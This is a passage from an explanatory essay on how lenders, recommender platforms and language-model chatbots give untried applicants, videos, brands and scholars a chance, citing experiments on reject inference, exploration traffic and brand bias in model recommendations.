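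One method matches each rejected applicant with similar approved ones and assumes they would have behaved alike. Mirpourian says this requires that the data include everything relevant to the decision and that the approved and rejected groups overlap. The first condition can fail when loan officers overrule the scorecard because they know something the data lack. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same problem about judges, who may see more than an algorithm does when they decide whom to release. The second condition fails for newcomers when a lender rejects every salaried applicant without a credit file, because it has no recent approved ones to match them with. Even the recorded facts may not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub's files show the amount that rejected applicants requested, but for borrowers they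 show an amount that the company may have reduced.

Other versions use the existing scorecard to guess the outcomes. A common one, *parceling*, divides rejected applicants into bands by score and labels a share of each band as defaulters. Suppose the example lender does this to 100 salaried applicants without a file. It estimates that 70 percent will repay, so it labels 70 as repaid and 30 as defaulted, and the group's record becomes 77 repaid out of 110. The estimate is still 70 percent, but its standard deviation has shrunk from 0.14 to 0.04. The lender has learned nothing, but further trials now look pointless because the standard deviation is smaller. Lenders can instead assume that rejected applicants default at a different rate from approved ones with the same score, but then the estimate depends on that assumption.

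*AI-BAAM* (2025) has a similar circularity. The study built a scorecard from the bank statements of small Malaysian firms whose loan applications had succeeded, then used it to score 264 rejected firms. None scored as low-risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected real credit risk. That may be right, but it depends on the patterns found among approved firms also holding among rejected ones, and no rejected firm's repayments were available to check that.

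PLOT also guesses outcomes, but it uses the guesses to choose whom to lend to and then replaces them with real outcomes. Reject inference usually leaves the guesses in the data. *Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference* (Ding and Sykes, 2026) proposes to "explore" by selecting the rejected applicants for whom several models' predictions differ most, which is a sensible way to find informative cases. The system then gives these applicants guessed labels and no loans, so it does not explore in the sense used here.

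The best evidence on how well the guessing works comes from *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), which used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 39,579 applications in the usual way, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random. The random approvals let the researchers test each method on the kind of people who actually apply. Among the randomly approved borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those approved in the usual way.

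The table compares some of the methods on the random sample. The AUC is the probability that a scorecard rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approves the 20 to 40 percent of applicants who look safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
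| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by the old scorecard's cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods barely improve on ignoring rejected applicants. The last, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, is cautious. It drops rejected applicants who are very unlike approved ones, because the scorecard's predictions for them are unreliable, and those who are nearly identical to approved ones, because they add little information. A simple model labels only the clearest remaining cases, and a more powerful model then trains on the result. In simulations, where the researchers knew every applicant's true outcome, the method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selective labels. Labeling every rejected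 applicant made scorecards worse. The paper calls the potential of reject inference to improve scorecards "modest".

Guessed outcomes were much more useful for estimating how well a scorecard will perform than for improving it. In the simulations, testing a scorecard on approved applicants suggested that about 1 percent of its loans would go bad, when the true figure was about 21 percent. On the Monedo data, adding rejected applicants with outcomes drawn at random according to their old scores cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better evaluation is worth about $29 per loan, because it helps a lender choose how many people to approve, while the improved scorecard is worth about $3. A lender can therefore benefit considerably from its rejected applications without making risky loans, though the researchers could confirm this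 only because Monedo had made 1,967 such loans.

### Lending to people the lender would have rejected

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, tested what happens when a lender approves some of the applicants it would normally reject. The lender, a large South African company, made four-month loans to the working poor at 11.75 percent a month, or about 200 percent a year. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Over two months in late 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 first-time applicants and judged the others either clearly unsuitable (705) or marginal (787). A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Applicants with better credit scores had a one in two chance of being selected, and the others had a one in four chance.

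The officers followed the instruction only 53 percent of the time, partly because their pay depended on loan performance. Of the 172 resulting loans, 71.5 percent were fully repaid, compared with 76.4 percent of the loans that officers had approved in the ordinary way. The officers were right that the marginal applicants were riskier, but they had set the cutoff too high, since Karlan and Zinman estimate that the lender made about $32 on each marginal loan. Karlan and Zinman warn that the exact figure rests on debatable assumptions.

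High interest rates made the trial cheap. On these terms a borrower repaid 1,470 rand for every 1,000 borrowed, so the lender would have broken even with 68 percent of borrowers repaying, even if defaulters had paid nothing. Random approval at Monedo would have been far more expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues' profit estimates assume an average loan of $375 at 17 percent interest. If the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, it breaks even when about 30 percent of loans go bad. At the random sample's default rate of 66 percent, it would lose about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 on the whole sample.

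The two lenders also tested different applicants. Monedo's sample included people it would normally have rejected outright, whereas the South African lender excluded the clearly unsuitable and let officers veto about half of the rest. The South African results therefore describe applicants near the cutoff, chosen partly by officers' judgment, and don't cover the 705 at the bottom. Trying people near the cutoff is also an established commercial idea. A filing in the Canadian Patents Database claims a method that groups rejected customers by how close they came to approval, selects from the closest group and replaces the credit model if a new one would approve more of the rejected applicants who turn out well. The filing does not show that any lender uses the method or profits from it.

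The marginal applicants in South Africa seem to have benefited on the whole. Six to twelve months later, those the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, although they also reported more stress. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a later experiment that randomly gave credit to marginal small-business owners in Manila. The results did not support the usual claim that such loans increase profits, business size and household spending, so approving more people near the cutoff will not always help them.

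Several recent studies examine ways to learn about rejected applicants without approving more of them. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences in the rules that past decision-makers applied. If one loan officer is more lenient than another, that officer's borrowers include people whom the stricter officer would have rejected, and their repayments provide some of the missing data. The method has no such data on applicants whom every officer would have rejected, and automation may remove the variation it depends on. On the platform studied in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), software makes every approval and pricing decision without human involvement. The data cover 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 but include repayments only for the loans the platform funded.

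### Whether better data would be enough

Many people in the industry would say that lenders need better information about applicants and don't need to experiment on them. Mike de Vere, chief executive of Zest AI, which sells credit models, told Quartz that its software uses hundreds of variables, compared with 15 to 20 in a traditional score, so lenders can approve more people at the same level of risk. Independent research supports part of this vendor's claim.

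Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit records of 50 million Americans. They found that a widely used score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate, measured by AUC, for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. To check how rejected applicants would have repaid, they looked at whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. As a natural experiment, they also studied loans made shortly before examinations of how well American banks serve their communities. Banks lend more at those times, so these loans show how applicants just below the usual cutoff repay.

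Using a more sophisticated model, training a separate model for each group, or giving disadvantaged groups more weight did little to close the gap in accuracy. About half of the gap came from disadvantaged groups' credit files, which had fewer loans, shorter histories or less variety. (Files with few entries are called *thin*.) Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders now reject even though lending to them would be worthwhile.

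This is good evidence that information matters more than modelling. Whether more information removes the need to explore depends on what is missing. Suppose the example lender obtains bank statements for the 100 self-employed people it lent to in the first year. Fifty had regular deposits, and 45 of them repaid. The other 50 had irregular deposits, and 25 of them repaid. Because the lender already has these outcomes, it can approve self-employed applicants with regular deposits at a profit without further trials. But it has only ten outcomes for salaried people without a file. Assuming that regular deposits mean the same thing for them may well be a good guess, but the lender can test it only by making loans.

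Alternative data, such as shopping habits, can also help predict who will repay a loan. Blumberg, in an article for Rice University's business school, describes work by Anderson, Lee and Yang (2025) on credit scoring in Peru that adds to the evidence for this. Buying items on sale, for example, seems to be a good sign. Lenders can use such data to give someone with no borrowing history an individual estimate instead of a group average, and a good estimate may lift that person above the cutoff without deliberate exploration. But someone first had to lend to shoppers and see who repaid. Lee recommends customizing the models for different situations, which requires outcomes from those situations.

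The most useful data for thin-file applicants are records of past loans, which people get only if someone lends to them. Blattner and Nelson use the term "credit score hysteresis" for this pattern, in which people who cannot borrow today have thin files tomorrow and so find it harder to borrow then. Exploration is a way to get better data here, because a first loan produces it. In the South African experiment, marginal applicants whom the computer had selected were 7.6 percentage points more likely than the others to have a credit score about a year after applying, in a sample where about one in ten had none. Two years after applying, the difference was 6.7 points. Among applicants with a score, those selected scored no lower than the others, and at this lender having a score raised the chance of approval by 19 percent.

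Other lenders can see those scores too. A lender that lends to a newcomer bears the whole loss if the loan goes bad, but if the newcomer repays, every competitor learns that too. Each lender may therefore prefer to wait for someone else to make the first loan, even when that loan would benefit the industry as a whole.

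## New items and new creators in recommender systems

When a video platform shows a newcomer's video, it loses only a few seconds of some viewers' attention, and it doesn't have to share what it learns with competitors. Platforms therefore have better reasons to explore than lenders do, and several reserve part of their traffic for exploration.

The *cold start* problem is how to rank an item or person with no interaction data yet. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that large recommenders receive millions of new items every day.

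### The popularity loop

A video recommender trains a model on a log of what people watched, liked or skipped. The model predicts how much each viewer would enjoy each video, and the system shows the videos with the highest predictions. Viewers can react only to what they see, and their reactions become training data for the next model. Exposure therefore produces data that leads to more exposure, and a new video has no such data until someone sees it.

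Platforms have the same selective-labels problem as lenders, but they select, observe results and retrain much faster, often updating their models every day. They also select in stages. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a short-video platform with billions of users. Several retrieval programs pick a few hundred candidates from billions of videos, a ranking model scores those candidates, and a last step arranges them on the page. If no retrieval program picks a new video, the ranking model never scores it, so raising that model's scores for newcomers would not help.

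Popular videos may be better, so the loop does not prove that newcomers deserve more views. It is hard to tell on a real platform, where we see only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories. Their study, known as the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, who could listen to, rate and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

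A song's share of downloads among people who saw no download counts measures its quality, meaning how much this audience liked it without prompting. The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so differences between them came from chance early downloads that later participants followed.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who saw no counts. In one experiment the website arranged the songs in a random grid. In another it listed them in order of downloads, which increased both the inequality and the differences between worlds. Better songs did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a related experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the counts, so that unpopular songs looked popular.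 For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this was not true of the market as a whole.

A low view count is therefore weak evidence that a video is bad, except perhaps at the extremes. The problem is probably worse for newcomers on real platforms than in the Music Lab, where all the songs started together, because a new video competes with videos that have had years to collect views. But the Music Lab had no personal recommendations, which can find an audience for a video that most people would skip.

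### How platforms give newcomers trials

In the Music Lab, some participants judged songs without seeing download counts. Platforms do something similar with *exploration traffic*, a set number of views reserved for new items. In a system that Wang and colleagues describe, which is in use on a large platform, new items compete for these views only with one another, not with established hits.

The simplest policy, giving every new item the same number of views, wastes many of them. Some items would succeed without help, others will fail regardless, and some need slightly more than the equal share. The engineers instead trained a model to predict *discoverability*, the probability that the main recommender will show an item at least a set number of times after its trial. The prediction depends on how many trial views the item gets, up to a fixed cap.

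Suppose the cap is 1,000 views. If the model predicts that a video will almost certainly become discoverable, the system gives it only enough views to be confident of this, perhaps 300. A video with a middling chance gets the full 1,000. A video with a very low chance gets a smaller number that rises if viewers like it. Wang and colleagues keep trials for these low-chance videos because the model may be wrong and they do not want the exploration system to become too exploitative.

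The model predicts very well, with an AUC of 0.96, but it predicts what the main recommender will later do with a video rather than how good the video is. If the main recommender undervalues some kind of video even after a trial, the model will learn to give such videos low scores, and later ones will get fewer trials. The views given to low-scoring items are the main protection against this, but the system cuts them first when uploads grow faster than exploration traffic.

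A trial also has to reach the right people. Most recommenders look for the best item for each user, and a new chess video may be nobody's best item even though some users would enjoy it. The same engineers and a colleague address this in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025). They represent the share of viewers who are satisfied with a new video by a Beta distribution, as in the translator example, and update it after every view. Before showing the video to someone, the system compares that person's predicted satisfaction p with the distribution's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and skips the person if

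p < μ − 2σ.

The table shows how this works for a video that starts with a prior of Beta(2, 8).

| Views so far | Satisfied viewers | Belief | Mean | Standard deviation | The system skips viewers with a prediction below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 0.12 | (skips nobody) |
| 20 | 9 | Beta(11, 19) | 0.37 | 0.087 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 200 | Beta(202, 308) | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.35 |

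At first the system has too little data to rule out any viewers. After 500 views, it can estimate that about 40 percent of viewers like the video, so it stops showing the video to people with a predicted satisfaction of 0.25. In a live test, this filter cut exploration views by 20 percent while increasing the number of videos that the main recommender could use by 10 percent. More newcomers succeeded with fewer trials because showing a good video to the wrong audience gives it a bad record. The number of trials can therefore be a misleading measure of newcomers' opportunities.

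### An app store that overrates entrants

*Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) uses unusually complete data from a leading Android app store in a large Asian country. When a user searches for a keyword, the store auctions one sponsored position above the ordinary results. It ranks apps by their bid times a quality score, which estimates the probability that a user who sees the app will install it. The top-ranked app wins the position, and the advertiser pays only if the user installs the app.

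An entrant is any app that is new to a keyword, even if it is well known elsewhere. Because entrants have no record for the keyword, the store starts each one's installation rate at a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean of 0.1. It then uses Thompson sampling, drawing each app's score at random from the current belief about its rate. The prior is very generous, since entrants' true installation rates have a mean of 0.0035 and a median of 0.0013, almost 80 times lower than the prior mean.

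As a result, entrants get trials. Among those that made their first bid in the first week of the data, 80 percent received at least 100 views over the next six months, and 20 percent received more than 1,000. But 100 views is a short trial, because an entrant with the median installation rate has only about a 12 percent chance of getting even one installation from them.

Rashid and colleagues simulated other priors. The total value of installations to advertisers was highest with a prior mean of 0.002, slightly above the median entrant's true rate. The store's revenue was highest with a mean of 0.1, the same as in the store's actual prior, and was about 32 percent higher than with a mean of 0.002.

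The difference comes from the price. Suppose an established app bids 5 and has an installation rate of 0.02, which gives a product of 0.1, and its closest rival has a product of 0.02. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is 0.02/0.02 = 1 per installation. Now an entrant bids 3. Using average scores instead of random draws, its expected rate is 0.1, so its product is 0.3 and it wins. After 21 views without an installation, its expected rate has fallen to 1/31 and its product to 0.097. The established app wins again, but now pays 0.097/0.02, or about 4.84 per installation. If the entrant has the median installation rate, its true product is about 0.004, below the rival's 0.02, so it should not have affected the price.

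Once the entrant starts losing, its inflated score falls only slowly, because random draws still let it win occasionally. The store profits from the inflation that remains. Under greedy choice, the score would stop falling.

This is evidence against starvation, because these entrants get more trials than efficiency seems to justify. But the simulations cover only one week of auctions, and over a longer period it would be worth spending more to find a good app. That could justify a prior somewhat above 0.002, though probably not one 50 times higher. The trials also go only to newcomers that can pay for them.

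### Taking views away from small creators, and giving them more

Several platforms have changed how much exposure small or popular creators get and measured the effects. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) reports two experiments that a large Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. The paper defines small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99 percent of creators on the platform.

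In December, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the candidate pool for 4.5 million viewers and left the pool unchanged for another 9.1 million. Over the 11-day experiment, viewers with the smaller pool watched 0.33 percent longer, or about 19 seconds a day for someone who watches 95 minutes a day.

The estimates imply that very active viewers, who were 1.8 percent of viewers but accounted for 42 percent of watching time, watched about 0.1 percent less. That decline is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so it could be chance, but the difference between their response and that of less active viewers is statistically significant. Hu and colleagues think active viewers value variety, and they found that small creators cover a wider range of topics.

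They attribute the overall gain to quality. Viewers watched at least 90 percent of the video in 16 percent of views for small creators, compared with 36 percent for other creators. But completion rates also depend on who sees the video. A recommender with little data on a creator will show the creator's videos to more uninterested viewers, who swipe past them, so part of the gap may come from the cold start.

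The experiment also provides little evidence on whether new creators get enough trials. Many creators with fewer than 1,000 followers have been posting for years without success, so they resemble the veteran translator more than the newcomer. During the test, viewers with the smaller pool could also still watch creators whom other viewers had discovered. If the platform had removed the videos for everyone, viewers would have discovered fewer creators over time.

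In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that hid popular creators instead. Over eight days in January 2021, another large video platform hid a random 15 percent of its most popular creators from a tenth of its users and used a second tenth as the control group. The hidden creators were fewer than 0.05 percent of all creators, but hiding them cut the typical follower count of the creators that users saw by 26 percent. Among 100,000 users who both watched and uploaded videos, those in the treatment group watched 1.34 percent less and uploaded 2.71 percent more than those in the control group.

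Both experiments suggest that viewers spend more time when the platform shows them established creators. Uploads may have risen because people who watched less had more time to make videos, or because the competition they saw was less intimidating. Zeng and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They modeled how users divide their time and concluded that, for several groups of users, the platform would do better to recommend somewhat less popular creators. That conclusion depends on how much an additional upload is worth. The extra videos were not noticeably better or worse than usual, and a platform with millions of uploads a day may not gain much from more of them. The creators who replaced the hidden ones were not necessarily newcomers.

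In Hu and colleagues' other experiment, the platform raised the ranking weight of videos by 480,048 small creators for two weeks in March 2022 and left the weight unchanged for another 480,353. The boosted creators got 266 percent more exposure, uploaded 5.9 percent more videos and replied to comments more often. The rates at which engaged viewers liked and commented on their videos did not change significantly.

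The boosted small creators also gained 290 percent more new followers than the control group, roughly in proportion to their extra exposure. This suggests they had room to grow, because the extra views should have produced fewer followers each if the platform had already been showing these creators to everyone likely to follow them. The figure is rough because a few creators gained enormous numbers of followers and the control group's average is very uncertain. At least a third of the average gain came from the 0.8 percent of small creators who already had the most views. The experiment measured followers and uploads only during the boost, so it does not show how many of these creators kept their new audience after it ended, which would be the real test of whether the trials had found good creators.

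### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

Platforms usually decide on changes with an *A/B test*, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group keeps the old one. Su and colleagues explain why this works badly for exploration. Suppose that exploring for all users would reduce watching time by 1 percent, but the good videos it found would add 3 percent, for a net gain of 2 percent. The platform tests exploration on 5 percent of users, which uncovers perhaps a twentieth as many good videos and adds 0.15 percent. The main recommender then shows those videos to the control group too, so both groups gain 0.15 percent, but only the test group loses 1 percent. The test therefore measures a 1 percent loss, even though exploring for all users would produce a 2 percent gain.

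Their solution is to divide the videos as well as the users. The treatment and control groups each get 5 percent of users and a separate 5 percent of videos. This keeps discoveries from leaking between the groups and gives each video as many trials as it would get if the whole platform explored. All of a creator's videos go to the same group.

In the control group, the existing recommender filled every position on the page without deliberate exploration. In the treatment group, the platform reserved some positions for videos that were recent or had few positive reactions, and a separate program picked these videos. A video lost its eligibility for these positions after a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only later reactions so that they would not mistake the trial views for success.

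The number of videos that got more than 100 positive reactions within a week rose by 119 percent, and the number with more than 1,000 rose by 58 percent. Over three months, the number with more than 10,000 rose by 48 percent, and the number with more than 10 million rose by 54 percent. So reserving positions uncovered future hits as well as modest successes. The gap between the groups also kept widening, and Su and colleagues found that this was because creators in the treatment group made more successful videos.

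Viewers have limited time, so some of these successes must have taken views from other videos. To find out whether a larger supply of successful videos benefits users, the researchers removed a random share of all videos from some users' recommendations for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the decline was larger when they removed more videos and grew over time. This is good evidence that the platform did not have a surplus of interchangeable videos, the condition under which greedy choice does well. It is weaker evidence for the value of newcomers, because random removal also takes away established hits. When Hu and colleagues removed only small creators' videos, watch time rose.

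Training data can leak between groups in the same way, since both groups normally use a model that learns from everyone's reactions. Su and colleagues therefore trained one model only on data from a group with exploration and another only on data from a group without it. They then ran both models with exploration turned off. Users of the model trained on exploration data were more satisfied, and the difference was still growing after three months.

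They also tried a subtler form of exploration, in which the ranking model draws each video's score at random from a distribution that is wider for videos whose scores are less certain. This raised the number of videos that passed 100 and 1,000 reactions by 5 to 6 percent, and also raised the number of satisfied daily users. The gain in successful videos was much smaller than the gain from reserved positions. One likely reason is that random scores help only videos that have already reached the ranking stage.

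Another weakness of short tests is that their effects can outlast them. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Late-night use by the viewers who got the boost instead rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

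Luo and colleagues think the boost acted as "forced exploration". The recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so those users had little chance to correct it. Their reactions to the videos they saw during the campaign changed what the system recommended afterwards, a lasting change that a test ending with the campaign would have missed. The celebrities were not newcomers, but their videos were new to these viewers, and a recommender can lack data on how a particular viewer will respond to a video even when it has plenty of data on the video itself. Exploration serves whatever goal the recommender has, and here it helped the platform keep people awake.

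### How much exploration is enough

In 2023, the version of Google's recommender that did not deliberately explore starved new videos, giving them fewer trials than a forward-looking platform would have. Adding exploration produced more successful videos and, in the test with random scores, more satisfied users. These results are the best evidence of starvation on a large platform.

Platforms do not necessarily give newcomers too little exposure today. The 2025 Google systems reserve traffic for new items and are designed to use it well, and the app store appears to test entrants more than it should. Wang and colleagues describe allocating billions of exploration views to millions of new items, which suggests an average of hundreds or thousands of views each. Three hundred views are enough to estimate a satisfaction rate of 30 percent to within about 5 points, if the video reaches the right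 audience. A creator dropped after that many views has probably had a fair trial.

But an average does not describe the videos at the bottom, and the rest of the information is private. Wang and colleagues do not disclose the total exploration budget, the cap on views per item, or the thresholds that separate promising items from unpromising ones. *Online Matching* (2023), which also describes a Google system, gives one of the few concrete figures. In one experiment, engineers divided roughly 10 million recent videos into ten parts and used 6 percent of user traffic to explore one part. The share of traffic that the platform normally devotes to exploration may be quite different. Hu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues could not name the platforms they worked with and had to report rescaled numbers.

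Outsiders therefore cannot check how many new videos get no trial at all, or whether the prediction model systematically gives some kinds of creator fewer views. They also cannot tell whether a platform sets its exploration budget by the long-run value of discoveries or by what would pass an ordinary A/B test. A platform has some reason to keep the exact rules secret, since people could use them to collect free views with worthless uploads. It could still publish the distribution of first-week views for new videos. It could also give a random sample of low-scoring videos a much longer trial and report how many turned out to be good.

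## Language models as allocators: famous names and early impressions

A video platform can reserve some views for new uploads, but when someone asks a chatbot which moisturizer to buy, it lists a few brands, and nobody reserves a place for an untried one. Its choices depend mainly on the underlying language model, which was trained on a vast amount of text and may also search the web before answering.

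Language models can shut out newcomers in two ways. With *name familiarity*, the model relies on an incumbent's name that appeared often in its training text when it has little other evidence. With *early settling*, the model gets feedback on its own choices and stops trying alternatives too soon. A shopping question usually involves only name familiarity, because the chatbot gets no feedback on whether the customer liked the product. An agent that hires for a firm and tracks how its hires perform can have both problems.

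### What a famous name is worth

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products and asked for a recommendation. One product in each list came from a real brand, such as CeraVe. The other nine had invented names, which the researchers had screened to make sure the models didn't associate them with any products. All ten listings showed the same price and ingredients, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

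A tiny bias would be enough to produce this result, because when ten options are otherwise equal, the slightest preference for one name can decide every trial. To measure the preference, Chu and Hou gave an invented brand a better listing than the real one and varied how much better it was. They estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3 percent lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. When the real brand had clearly worse specifications, the models chose it only about 3 percent of the time.

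The models differed widely from one another, which the averages do not show. With the smallest rating advantage in the experiment, the invented brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini, 83 percent with Gemini 3 Flash and 22 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude, the invented brand's win rate levelled off at about 42 percent however large its rating advantage, so the figure of 0.075 stars does not apply to that model.

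Chu and Hou also calculate that brand accounts for 1.2 percent of the variation in how the models ranked products, against 82.4 percent for rating, price and reviews. Those shares depend on how different the researchers made the products. The name hardly mattered for high- and low-quality products, but among those of medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.50 out of 10 and the invented brands 5.62. A newcomer whose product is about as good as everyone else's can therefore face a large disadvantage, even though brand explains little of the variation overall.

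The invented brands were also unusual newcomers because each had 5,000 reviews, which gave the model plenty of evidence about its products. Most real newcomers start with no reviews, while the CeraVe cream that ChatGPT ranked first in a May 2026 answer had 186,900. More reviews helped the invented brands, so having none would presumably hurt, but the experiment did not test an unfamiliar brand with no reviews.

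### Why the brand studies seem to disagree

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, used longer and more realistic material. They asked four models to rank five real product pages in response to a shopping question. On one page they replaced the brand and product names with invented ones and left every other word unchanged. The page's average rank worsened from 3.21 to 3.65, equivalent to dropping one place in 44 of every 100 rankings.

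They then rewrote the page to improve it, without adding or removing any facts. One version put the decisive information first, one was more fluent and one sounded more authoritative. The rewrites gained about 0.02 positions on average, and the results rule out a gain larger than 0.05. They therefore did not close the gap, whereas a small rating advantage had closed it for two of Chu and Hou's three models.

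These results are consistent because a higher rating adds evidence about the product, unlike a better-written page. The models in both studies respond to facts, and a newcomer has few to offer. The names also had less influence in the ranking test because the five pages described different products, which gave the models other grounds for choosing.

When Monaco and colleagues put other real brands' names on the page in the ranking test, a better-known brand did not rank significantly higher than a lesser-known one, but even the lesser-known brand ranked 0.19 positions above an invented one. Among the names in this test, whether the model recognized a brand seems to have mattered more than how famous it was, so a small established firm gets much of the benefit and a new one gets none. Chu and Hou argue that their own result reflects a preference for the known brand and not a penalty for unknown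 names, so the two studies differ on this point.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little sign of a bias towards popular brands. They asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five categories, and repeated each request 40 times. The models never named some very large brands, such as Craftsman among cordless drills and L.L.Bean among hiking jackets. Disney Cruise Line hardly ever appeared, while the less prominent Viking did well.

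The researchers measured popularity by *salience*, a market-research score for how readily consumers think of a brand. When they looked at other measures, the number of Google searches for a brand best predicted how prominently the models recommended it. Monaco and colleagues had measured popularity by Google searches. In their audit of 19,200 answers from three chatbots, a brand with ten times as many searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per 100. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, and much of their disagreement is over what counts as popular.

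| Study | What the model received | Brands unknown to the model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and Hou | Ten short product listings | Nine, each with 5,000 reviews | The known brand wins every tie but usually loses to a slightly better product |
| Monaco and colleagues, ranking test | Five real product pages | One, when the page has invented names | Invented names cost 0.44 positions |
| Monaco and colleagues, audit | A shopping question | None | Brands with more Google searches appear somewhat more often |
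| Malthouse and colleagues | A request for up to five brands | None | Salience matters little and search interest matters more |

The two studies in the lower rows compare established brands with one another. The audit included only brands that at least one chatbot had mentioned five or more times, so it left out any brand that no chatbot mentioned. Both studies are useful for a marketing manager at Craftsman, but they cannot measure what happens to a firm that opened last month.

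None of the studies checked whether the recommended products were better. Some preference for a known name is reasonable, since the seller writes the product page and an established brand has a reputation to lose. A model that ranks an unknown brand slightly lower may be forecasting accurately, but like the greedy marketplace, it ignores what could be learned by trying the brand.

### Ways around the name

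In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, web search barely changed the advantage of famous brands, even though it lets a model read about brands that did not exist when it was trained. A tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand went with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers without web search and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that a model writes its own search queries. Of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned in travel, 45 percent of the most popular were already in its first round of searches, before it had read any results, compared with 7 percent of the least popular.

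A small test by Chu and Hou had the opposite result. A separate program ranked ten products by how well their descriptions matched the request, ignoring fame, and passed only the best matches to the model. The real, famous brand ranked 8.5 out of 10 on average. When the program passed on five products, the famous brand never reached the model, so the model never recommended it. When the program passed on all ten, the famous brand won every time, as before. Whether search helps newcomers therefore depends on who or what decides which pages the model reads.

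More specific requests help some of the brands that models overlook. Craftsman appeared in none of the lists when Malthouse and colleagues asked simply for a cordless drill, but in 35 percent when they described a customer, such as a weekend hobbyist who learns from online videos. L.L.Bean rose only from zero to 5 percent. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, adding a description of a buyer on a tight budget weakened the link between popularity and mentions by about a fifth. This resembles the way varied tastes let a greedy recommender reach niche videos. Specific requests help only if the model has information connecting the brand with the need, and both Craftsman and L.L.Bean have been selling products for generations.

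Newcomers can also win recommendations by making claims about themselves. Chu and Hou kept all the specifications equal but added invented clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description, and the models recommended that brand 73 percent of the time. The false claims helped as much as 0.17 extra stars. Phrases about limited stock had little effect. When all nine unknown brands made such claims, the claims cancelled out and the known brand again won 94 percent of the time. In the 1,414 trials where only some unknown brands made claims, the models never recommended an unknown brand that made none.

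A language model that treats unchecked claims as evidence harms newcomers by giving their opportunities to whoever lies. Testing a product would expose the lie, but a chatbot receives no data on how the products it recommends perform.

### Recommending scholars

When a student asks a model for a possible supervisor, or a recruiter asks for candidates, the newcomers are people early in their careers. In the first of a series of audits titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for experts in physics and compared the answers with publication records. The models mostly named real scientists but favoured senior, highly cited ones.

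In a follow-up under the same title, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models and several settings that users can change, including temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising the temperature made the lists vary more between requests, but the scholars on them were no more diverse. This kind of random variation is a weak substitute for exploration because it reshuffles names that were already likely, and the model does not learn from the outcome.

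Asking for a diverse list changed who appeared but also increased the share of names that matched no author in the American Physical Society's publication records. That share may overstate the loss of accuracy, since it includes real physicists who have published only elsewhere, and newcomers have had less time to publish anywhere. Adding web search to two Gemini models kept the lists accurate but reduced their gender and ethnic diversity.

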